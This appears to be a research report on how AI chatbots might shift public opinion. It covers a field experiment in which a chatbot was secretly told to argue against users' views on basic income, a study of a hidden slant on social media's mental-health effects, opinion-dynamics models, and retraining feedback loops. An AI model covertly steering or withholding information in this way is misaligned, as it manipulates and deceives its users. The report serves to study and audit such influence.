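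The experiments could overestimate or underestimate unnoticed influence. An everyday answer with a slight slant is a much weaker stimulus than a chatbot making the best case it can. But a slant that nobody notices would also meet less resistance. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the experiments with voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, which gave them a chance to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who know a chatbot's instructions can be much harder to persuade.

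People who use AI the most may be the hardest for it to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that frequent AI users changed their beliefs less than others in response to the chatbot, while people who trusted AI more changed theirs more. These are only associations, and people who use AI every day may also come to trust it.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that comes closer to everyday use, because the chatbot's task was to answer a question rather than win an argument. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about them and rated their trust again. The researchers gave each chatbot a left-wing or right-wing outlook and let it search only news outlets from that side. Colour-coded labels showed the political leaning of the chatbot's sources.

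People changed their trust in the headlines even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. This mostly helped them, because correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. But trust also shifted when the chatbot was wrong, and even when it gave no clear verdict.

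## Covert persuasion over eight weeks of ordinary use

Simon argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that AI's persuasive ability may be harder to turn into real-world influence than the experiments on overt persuasion suggest. Tadepalli went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency can already use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible somewhere. Tadepalli saw no evidence of them.

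A week after that essay, Joshua Kalla of Yale University, with Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski of Columbia University, published the most direct test so far. They built a chatbot, had thousands of people use it for everyday tasks, and secretly told it to argue against some users' views. They thought the effect could be smaller than in survey experiments, because the chatbot might have few chances to raise a political topic, or larger, because people might trust a familiar assistant more and it could repeat its arguments for weeks.

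### How the experiment worked

The chatbot resembled ChatGPT or Claude. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and participants could install it on their phones. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless they switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which 28% did at least once during the eight weeks. The researchers asked people who already used another AI system to bring a summary of their preferences from it, so the chatbot would have some information about them from the start.

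In the summer of 2026 the team emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The participants were somewhat more Democratic and more likely to vote than the average registered voter. For four weeks they earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

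The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. The 1,106 people in the control group went on using the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. For the 1,422 people in the covert group, the chatbot had an extra hidden instruction to argue for or against universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The remaining 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

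Kalla and colleagues chose basic income because it should be an easy topic for covert persuasion. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many people have no settled view. It is also easy to bring into conversations about work, money or the effects of AI. AI companies have a plausible interest in promoting it. Sam Altman, for example, chairs OpenResearch, a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to jobs lost to AI.

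The chatbot argued against each person's existing opinion, so it argued for basic income with 519 people and against it with 903. With the few who were neutral, it argued for a randomly chosen side. The researchers counted any movement towards the chatbot's side as positive, so shifts in opposite directions didn't cancel out.

The chatbot could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get the usual advice, then a remark that some people propose regular payments to everyone, with a reason to like or dislike the idea. A second AI model judged whether each mention seemed natural, and if a mention in a closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any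 subjects they liked.

### A shift of 0.034 standard deviations

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The covert group had moved 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the chatbot's side relative to the other two groups combined, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069 SD). The other two groups were combined because neither had been exposed to any persuasion by then.

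Some participants then had the overt conversation, while everyone else chatted with an AI about autumn. The overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The researchers also treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation by 21 points.

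The researchers also asked one of the questions in seven weekly surveys. The difference between the covert group and the others stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, was never distinguishable from zero, and showed no clear upward trend. This is evidence against a rapid build-up, but it is weaker evidence against slow accumulation than the eight-week duration suggests, because much of the persuasion came late.

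After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income, although Kalla and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to. They therefore added a news story about the economy to each person's daily digest and, a week later, began suggesting money and the economy as conversation topics. They made both changes in all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income. They estimate that reaching 60% without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

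Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, so the subject came up in about two conversations per person. Most participants therefore saw at most a few sentences of covert persuasion over the eight weeks.

### Why the effect was so small

The models could persuade people. Before the experiment, the researchers had 1,000 other people each talk to a model once, about either basic income or something unrelated. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD.

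Rarity is the obvious explanation, and a simple correction shows how much it can account for. Some mentions of basic income were too hedged to count as arguing the intended side, so the researchers measured the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot did argue that side. Among those who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised this share by 51 percentage points. If the persuasion affected only these additional people, they must have moved by about 0.07 SD on average to produce the overall shift of 0.034 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.51). The paper's own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

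That is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. If covert arguments had worked as well as the overt conversation on the people they reached, the average shift would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36), more than five times what the researchers found. Rarity therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

The mentions were also short. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and some of those words only explained what basic income is. Participants who heard the chatbot argue its side did so in about 2.7 conversations on average, or roughly 150 words over the eight weeks. Length can't fully explain the smaller effect either, because these participants read perhaps two-thirds as much about basic income as people in the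 overt conversation, but their views moved only a fifth as far. The setting may matter more than the word count, since a remark at the end of budgeting advice gets less attention than an argument that answers the reader's objections.

Another possibility is that the effect faded before the survey. To check this, the researchers looked separately at people who had recently written something that could have led the chatbot to bring up basic income.

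| Participants | Number | Shift from being in the covert group | Estimated shift among those reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completed the survey | 2,566 | 0.034 SD | 0.068 SD |
| Had an opening in the previous seven days | 1,834 | 0.059 SD | 0.087 SD |
| Had an opening in the previous 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |

The pattern fits fading, and if the 24-hour figure is right, fading accounts for about another factor of two. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the rows contain different kinds of people. Someone who wrote about the economy the day before the survey probably does so often. The chatbot also didn't use most of its openings, mentioning basic income in only 11% of the covert group's conversations that contained an opening.

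Fading also complicates the main comparison, because the researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation within minutes. If that effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the large British experiments, it would be about 0.14 SD a month later. That would be twice, rather than five times, the covert effect among those reached. Kalla and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

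The researchers tested whether more exposure produced more change. To predict how often the chatbot would find an opening with each person, they replayed that person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that the effects of repeated mentions don't add up. If each persuasive conversation had added an equal share of the total effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, a difference too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

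### What users noticed

The final survey also asked people to rate the chatbot. Compared with the control group, the covert group agreed slightly more that it "felt biased" (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). Both differences were between 0.12 and 0.13 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in eight giving a rating one point higher. The overt conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.28 and 1.55 SD.

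Most people in the covert group therefore seem to have noticed little or nothing, although 40% of them had nothing to notice. The average doesn't show whether a few people detected the persuasion or many felt vaguely uneasy. All participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice even less. Participants rated the chatbot rather than their own opinions, so the ratings don't show whether people whose views shifted were aware of the change.

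People in the covert group were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Kalla and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, and that a company wanting a larger effect would have to persuade more aggressively and be easier to detect. However, the covert group did not trust the chatbot less or send it significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks. The number of messages is a poor test because the researchers were paying for conversations. A commercial deterrent also depends on users having a better alternative, which they would not have if rival chatbots shared the same slant.

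### A side experiment on social media

A smaller experiment on the same platform was closer to how an ordinary slant might work. In late July, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to stress the benefits of social media for mental health and not to volunteer the harms. The chatbot gave the other half a balanced account. By this report's definitions, the persuasion was neither fully covert nor overt, because participants knew the topic and only the slant was hidden.

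The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of the covert remarks on basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and it then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. Nine weeks after the instruction ended, it was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero.

The effect varied across the five questions that make up the average. Participants who had used the slanted version became less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider it harmful. Their views on banning children under 16 from social media hardly moved. The most persistent change was in the belief about scientists, which was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the instruction ended. Beliefs about what experts think may be easier to shift than views on policy, because most people have no independent way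 of knowing what experts think. But with five questions and seven surveys, some such differences will appear by chance, and the researchers did not preregister this experiment.

The slanted instruction was to phrase web searches to find evidence of benefits and to cite pages that supported those benefits, so it affected sources as well as arguments. The experiment can't separate the effect of the chosen sources from that of the chatbot's own words, but it shows that a hidden slant can produce a measurable shift that lasts for weeks once people are discussing the subject.

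### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

If a chatbot can slant a subject only after people raise it, how often they discuss politics with it limits its political influence. The best figures come from one company, in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyzed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in only about one in ten thousand.

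*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses a separate dataset that Anthropic publishes and finds that only about half a percent of US conversations are about politics, which ranks next to home furnishing as a topic. The 5.75% figure is probably higher because Anthropic's broader category includes people following the news or trying to use a government service. Only 3% of the political conversations in the separate dataset ended in advice or a recommendation.

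During the eight weeks, about 0.7% of conversations on the field experiment's platform concerned the midterm elections. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, while economic problems came up in 1.8% and everyday money and work in 4.5%. A company that tried the same method on abortion would have had far fewer opportunities to persuade users than the researchers had with basic income.

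These shares are low, but people have many conversations. Someone who has ten a week has 520 a year, and at 5.75% about 30 of them would touch on politics or social issues. These 30 would not be spread evenly across users, however. Kalla and colleagues point out that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that engaged people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

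The shares also rise at election time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was for a judge's seat or a ballot measure. Voters often know little about such contests, and asking for help gives the chatbot a chance to influence them, which it rarely had in the field experiment. A slant might have more effect there than in a Senate race, though nobody has yet measured it.

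### How far the result reaches

The field experiment is strong evidence about one scenario, in which a company secretly adds a single political cause to its chatbot's instructions and has the chatbot mention it in passing. That would probably move opinion very little over eight weeks. Some features of the study, including the choice of topic, the payments and the prompts to talk about the economy, made persuasion easier than normal. But the instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not retrain the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could, which made persuasion harder.

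The claim about drift concerns chatbots whose slant is in their answers to the questions people ask, so they don't need to change the subject to express it. Someone who asks whether rent control reduces the supply of housing gets the slanted answer the first time, and may have good reason to trust it. The covert remarks on basic income were unrequested opinions, so they did not test how much people defer to answers they asked for. The social media experiment is a better guide to that, and its effect was five times as large.

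The main experiment also did not test a slant across many topics. A general slant would appear in far more than 3.4% of conversations. It wouldn't necessarily move any single opinion further, since each topic might still come up only a few times a year, but it could shift many opinions a little at once. The main experiment did not change the chatbot's choice of sources either, and Kalla and colleagues accept that biased sources could have larger effects than those they observed.

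The study also didn't test people who already agreed with the chatbot, because the chatbot always argued against its users' views. An ordinary slant would reach supporters as well as opponents, and might make the supporters more certain of their view. The study lasted eight weeks, and the typical person read only a few sentences on the topic in that time, so we can't tell from it what happens over years.

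In reply to part of this, the researchers argue that a company steering its users towards the left or right in general would have to alter answers on many topics, which would give outside auditors more chances to catch it. They suggest that auditors send chatbots the same questions repeatedly and watch for answers that become more political.

This reply works well when someone deliberately changes a chatbot, because auditors can compare its answers before and after the change. It works less well for a slant that a model acquired from its training data and has had since its release, because no earlier neutral version exists. Auditors would then have to decide what a balanced answer looks like, or find a task that includes a standard for comparison, such as editing a post when the user's original is available.

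## How small individual shifts add up across a population

The experiments described so far measured each person separately. In the eight-week field study, nobody checked whether participants who warmed to basic income then persuaded a husband or a colleague. If that happens, a slant can reach people who never use AI, and it can reach users again through their friends. A small effect on each person might then grow as it spreads, or other influences might outweigh it. No experiment has followed a slant through a whole society, so researchers mostly study the question with mathematical models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

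### A model of people who influence one another

In 1974 Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions around them. If everyone in the group is connected, they all end up agreeing, which real societies plainly don't. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, avoids this by having people hold on to part of the view they started with. In each round:

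*new opinion* = *L* × *original opinion* + (1 − *L*) × *average opinion of contacts*

*L* is a person's stubbornness, a number between 0 and 1. The average of their contacts' opinions gives more weight to some contacts than to others, since a close friend usually matters more than an acquaintance. Suppose a resident with an *L* of 0.3 first rates the traffic charge at 40 out of 100, and their contacts average 60. The resident's new opinion is 54 (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60). By the next round the contacts' opinions have moved too, and the resident averages again, still giving a weight of 0.3 to the original 40.

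Experiments have supported this model in small and medium-size groups (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*). *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites the view that it is the only model of its kind that researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments with people. But a city is much larger than those groups, and its residents also hear from newspapers, politicians and strangers.

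Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI system that sits between people and changes how their opinions come across, for example by polishing their posts. If a contact holds opinion *x*, readers perceive *f*(*x*) instead:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *v* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a post's distance from *v* that remains after the edit. With *v* at 60 and *m* at 0.8, a post at 40 reads as 44 and a post at 90 as 84, so every post moves a fifth of the way towards 60. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra contact whose opinion is always 60, which the researchers call an "invisible neighbor".

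If the city's average opinion is 40, a single round of editing makes it look like 44. This 4-point difference is the one-off bias, which equals (1 − *m*) × (*v* − *starting average*).

### Three worked cases

Over many rounds, the average can move by more or less than the one-off bias. With an *L* of 0.3, people give 0.7 of the weight to their contacts' posts, so in the first round the city's average moves by 2.8 points (0.7 × 4). In the second round, the contacts' real opinions have also risen by 2.8 points. Four-fifths of that rise survives the editing and readers take in 0.7 of what is left, which adds another 1.6 points. The next round adds 0.9, and the steps keep shrinking. Together they add up to:

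*long-run shift* = *one-off bias* × (1 − *L*) / (*L* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *m*))

The fraction is the amplification factor. Here it is 0.7 / 0.44, or 1.59, so the average rises by 6.4 points in the long run, from 40 to 46.4. The table compares this case with two others. All three have a starting average of 40 and a neutral point of 60.

| Stubbornness *L* | Share surviving the edit *m* | Amplification factor | One-off bias | Long-run shift |
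|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.59 | 4 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.74 | 2 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 4 points | 2.4 points |

The AI in the middle row edits more gently than the others but shifts the city's views the most, because the residents there give little weight to their original views. In the bottom row, stubborn residents dampen the bias. The factor exceeds 1 only when *m*(1 − *L*) is larger than *L*, which is impossible if *L* is 0.5 or more. So a population whose members give at least half the weight to their original views will always dampen the bias, whichever AI they use.

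A large factor can also accompany a tiny shift, since the factor is highest when the AI barely changes anything. The distance the average moves towards the AI's neutral point may be a more informative measure. In the three cases, the average covers 32%, 47% and 12% of the distance and then stops, so in this model a constant slant doesn't keep pushing opinion further in one direction.

If the AI disappeared, the average would gradually return to 40, because everyone still gives some weight to the opinion they started with. With an *L* of 0.3, the shift would shrink by 30% each round. But a round has no fixed length, so we can't use the model to predict whether a shift takes weeks or decades to build up or fade.

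The formula for the amplification factor holds if everyone is equally stubborn, every post goes through the same AI, and everyone has the same total influence on others. A network of friends who influence each other equally can meet the last condition, but a network in which celebrities have millions of followers does not.

### Simulations on real networks

To relax some of these assumptions, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the model on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. Their main results use the Twitter data, which contain about 81,000 users and 1.8 million links. They replaced the straight-line formula for *f* with curves fitted to the edits that Gemma 3 12B had made to real texts. In each simulation, a random share of users sent every post through the AI and the rest never did.

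For abortion, the researchers started with 40% of users leaning in favour and 60% against. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against. With AI, it moved towards support, and moved further when more people used the AI.

They then varied stubbornness and the initial split between the two sides, and compared simulations in which 60% of users relied on the AI with ones in which nobody did. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. The 8.9 is the highest figure across many combinations of settings, so it isn't a forecast. Under the simple formula, a factor that high would require an *L* of about 0.1 or less.

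Only the network links and the AI's edits came from data. The researchers drew users' stubbornness at random around a value they chose. They also assigned the original opinions at random, so the simulated users don't cluster with like-minded people as real ones often do. Simulated readers take every edited post at face value, whereas a real person who knows that a friend hates the traffic charge might not be misled by one positive post about it.

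The most important assumptions are probably that influence weights and AI use never change. For 100 rounds, nobody unfollows anyone or starts to trust a friend less, and the same users edit all their posts with AI. The shift lasts only as long as the exposure does, so it persists because these conditions stay constant. Real products are less constant. LinkedIn, for example, withdrew its editing feature.

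The researchers also ran a version of the simulation in which people became less stubborn when their contacts disagreed with them, and less likely to use AI when their own opinions were strong. The shift was larger when AI use fell more steeply with strength of opinion, even though the AI then edited fewer posts. It was also larger when disagreement reduced stubbornness less, whereas in the main simulations less stubborn users shifted more. The researchers don't explain either result, so it is hard to say how the main findings would change with more realistic behaviour.

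### When changed views become training data

In these simulations, the AI stays the same while people change. But companies retrain their models, partly on text and ratings from people whom earlier models may have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a population with false beliefs that are hard to dislodge, because people and AI keep reinforcing each other's errors.

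In their mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same quantity, such as the number of cars that a charge would keep out of the city centre. People keep receiving new evidence, with random errors. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimates, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident people, and the cycle repeats. Lock-in is certain when:

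(*N* − 1) × *a* × *h* > 1

*N* − 1 is the number of people, *a* is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and *h* is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's estimate as being as trustworthy as one's own. With 100 people, weights above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Past it, confidence in the shared estimate grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence soon makes no difference.

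With a million people, weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. For example, a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI's weights on all its users add up to 1, the condition becomes *h* > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The result therefore depends on whether the AI treats agreement among a million users as a million separate pieces of evidence or as one.

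The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief would be. If a million people start with independent and unbiased evidence, most of their early errors should cancel out and they could lock in an estimate very close to the truth, but a slant they all shared would not cancel out.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion. If each new version of a language model learns from 90% text written by the previous version and 10% fresh text that no model has influenced, the gap between the model's output and the fresh text shrinks by a tenth with each retraining. After 22 retrainings, only about a tenth of the gap is left. The gap closes more slowly if developers keep all the old AI-written text, but it still closes if they keep adding fresh text at a steady rate.

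Hardt assumes a source of data that the AI never affects, while in the model with lock-in, the AI learns only from beliefs it has already influenced. Text by people whose views AI has shifted would not count as fresh in Hardt's sense, even if they wrote every word themselves.

In the traffic charge example, the edited posts in the first case in the table above end up averaging 49.1. Suppose the company retrains the AI to treat 49.1 as neutral, and repeats this with the new average each time opinion settles. The neutral point falls from 60 to 49.1, then to 44.1 and 41.9, and approaches the residents' original average of 40. Retraining removes the slant because the residents' original opinions keep pulling the posts back toward 40.

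Suppose instead that the opinions people have reached become the next generation's original opinions. Residents then start the second cycle at 46.4 rather than 40, and after a few more cycles they and the AI both settle at about 47. Nothing in the model would bring them back to 40, because nobody holds the old view any more.

The speed of retraining may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a majority and a minority who learn mainly from their own group and from an AI that averages everyone's views. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting the two groups in its training data bring the final consensus closer to the average of everyone's original information, across a wide range of levels of segregation and AI use. If it updates too quickly, practically no weighting does so across that whole range, because the AI keeps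 learning from beliefs it has only just shaped.

Giving the majority too much weight makes the consensus worse at any speed, at least when both groups rely on the AI equally. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its fair share of the weight is two-thirds, and the AI always does harm when the majority gets more than 80%.

### Tests of the loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on such a loop. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

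A new group of people then judged faces, giving an initial answer for each one before seeing the classifier's. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before this stage to 56.3% during it and 61.4% in its last part. When people took the classifier's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the right answer is hard to predict, always guessing the more common one improves a system's score. The classifier answered "more sad" every time when it was trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It showed a bias of only 3% when it was trained on mostly correct answers with the same slight tilt. Opinions on contested topics are inconsistent too, but a language model is very different from a small image classifier and may not exaggerate bias in the same way. Glickman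 and Sharot also didn't retrain the classifier on the people it had influenced, so they tested only one round of the feedback loop.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, expecting it to fall faster after the service switched to a model trained on newer human data. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, they found such a downturn at all three switches they could examine. But over the whole year, variety in these ideas fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

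They describe this evidence as preliminary. It also concerns what people wrote about rather than what they believed, and people may simply have used the new versions for different tasks.

Other studies use AI models in place of people. Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano repeatedly consult an "authority", also GPT-4.1 Nano, that summarised the group's views. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the group's views clustered near one extreme by the end.

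In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) use "invisible hand" to describe the idea that as millions of people consult AI for their own purposes, its answers gradually change what seems reasonable or normal. They simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. The simulated people rated each statement on a five-point scale over several rounds, after hearing from their contacts and, in some groups, from an AI adviser.

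In mixed groups, an adviser told to disagree with people changed the final average rating by 0.12 points compared with groups that had no adviser, and by 0.21 points when it had a profile of each person. A neutral adviser changed the rating by 0.07 points in mixed groups and 0.12 in like-minded ones, perhaps because like-minded people otherwise push each other towards extremes. These figures count differences in either direction, so some of the smaller ones may be chance variation between simulations. The advisers that agreed or disagreed adapted their position to each person, unlike a system that favours the same side with everyone.

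A more basic problem with these simulations is that the population may move towards one side because the model already leaned that way, rather than because anyone persuaded it (*Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, 2026). Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found that language models in a network tend to return to an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Allowing for this tendency reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano may therefore agree mainly because they are copies of the same model. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on people, which is about as much as such simulations can support.

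### What can cancel a shift

Rival AI systems offset each other's influence if their slants differ. In the first worked case, suppose 70% of residents use a system with a neutral point of 60 and the other 30% use an equally strong one with a neutral point of 20. The average neutral point, weighted by use, is 48, so the city moves only 2.5 points instead of 6.4. If residents were split evenly between the two systems, the city wouldn't move.

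Competition between companies doesn't guarantee this, because the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly edited posts in the same direction, although Grok's explanations of posts about abortion leaned the other way. A population can also become more divided while its average stays the same. If the two halves of an evenly split city never talk to each other, one ends up at 46.4 and the other at 33.6.

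Acemoglu and colleagues modelled separate sources that each specialise in one topic and learn from the people who know it best, as a local newspaper might. In their model, these sources always improve learning, and replacing them with a single general AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

Newspapers and broadcasters can also limit how far opinion shifts. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the fixed view in the Friedkin-Johnsen model can come from the media as well as from a person's original opinion. Suppose residents give 0.3 of the weight to their original opinion, 0.3 to a local newspaper whose coverage stays at 40, and 0.4 to their contacts. The result is the same as with a stubbornness of 0.6, so the city moves by 2.4 points instead of 6.4. The newspaper has this effect only while its coverage is independent. If its journalists rely on the same AI for research and drafting,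 its coverage may start to shift in the same direction as everyone else's opinions.

How settled people's views already are probably matters most, and this varies by topic. Someone who has argued about abortion for 20 years is likely to be far more stubborn about it than the main simulations assume, with their stubbornness value of 0.3. The same person may never have thought about traffic charges and so may have almost no existing view of them. Amplification is therefore more plausible for new or obscure questions than for the long-running disputes that researchers usually study.

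Repeated exposure can add up only so far, because its effects fade. Suppose slanted answers push a resident 1 point in the same direction every month, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains from one month to the next. This 40% is roughly the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained a month after one openly persuasive conversation. The total shift then levels off at about 1.7 points (1 / 0.6), however long the exposure lasts.

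Repeated pushes can add up over time if a small part of each one never fades. In the ten-month study with debaters and canvassers, about 15% of the AI's effect remained. If that 15% were permanent, monthly pushes of 1 point would add 1.8 points a year until people had little room left to move. Drift over decades may therefore depend more on whether that last 15% eventually fades than on how far a single answer moves people.

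## When a shift in belief helps or harms truth-seeking

A slow change in what a society believes can be an improvement. If chatbots keep telling people that vaccines don't cause autism, and fewer people believe they do as a result, average belief has moved closer to the truth. But people also need to be able to find out when they are wrong. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with how well people, taken together, can reason, arrive at true beliefs and keep their sources of information in good order. AI could make beliefs more accurate while weakening the habits and institutions that correct mistaken ones.

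### The case that AI restores expert influence

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks the change will mostly be for the better. The word "technocratising" comes from his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Williams, as quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, argues that social media moved influence from experts and editors to "the masses' beliefs, biases and preferred communication styles", and that language models move it back.

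Williams expects this partly because companies want to sell expert-level intelligence, and a chatbot that spread partisan or false claims would be a worse product and could bring lawsuits. Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, in which specialists would gather the facts and explain them to the public. He thinks chatbots have advantages over human specialists because they can answer each person's particular question and deal patiently with doubts, without making anyone feel looked down on.

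Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that some technologies, such as the printing press and social media, exposed people to more conflicting accounts of the world, while others, such as American network television from the 1950s, drew people's accounts together. Matthews puts language models in the second group because they answer nearly everyone the same way until a user gives them context. After an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Matthews writes that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers.

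Some evidence supports this optimism. In the Financial Times analysis described earlier, chatbots drew simulated hardliners towards expert views. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested an accurate AI on real people in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 1,265 people rated how far they believed political statements, read three responses and could then revise their ratings. For some participants, all three responses came from other people. For the rest, one came from an AI that had the correct answer and adapted its message to the reader. On a five-point scale, ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the AI and 0.10 without it.

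Participants then chose whom to follow. Not counting the AI itself, those with the AI chose people whose ratings were 1.55 points from the truth on average, compared with 2.02 points in the other group. Some of this gap may exist because the people available to follow had also become more accurate. Still, the AI seems to have influenced whom people listened to as well as what they believed. As the researchers point out, a malicious AI might use the same methods to spread false beliefs.

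Williams and Matthews both have reservations. Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society". Matthews is mainly unsure how common sycophancy is. He also acknowledges that network television had faults. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that the broad agreement of that period helped the American government wage a war "in the name of lies".

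Roper objects that although influence may return to expert opinion, a few AI companies would control how that opinion reaches the public. Google has already begun testing a feature that rewrites publishers' headlines.

AI may also weaken the influence of individual experts. Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that it will reduce their "intellectual market power", and opens with the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and often used his status to dismiss critics. This is compatible with Williams's view. A patient who can ask a chatbot what most studies found may defer less to one confident scientist and more to the scientific consensus. That would help when the consensus is right, but someone who correctly disagrees with it might find it harder to be heard.

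### Why shared errors are harder to catch

Even if an AI is right more often than its users, the users who defer to it all make the same mistake when it is wrong. Shared mistakes don't cancel out the way independent ones tend to. If 1,000 people guess a quantity independently, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is usually much closer to the truth than a typical guess.

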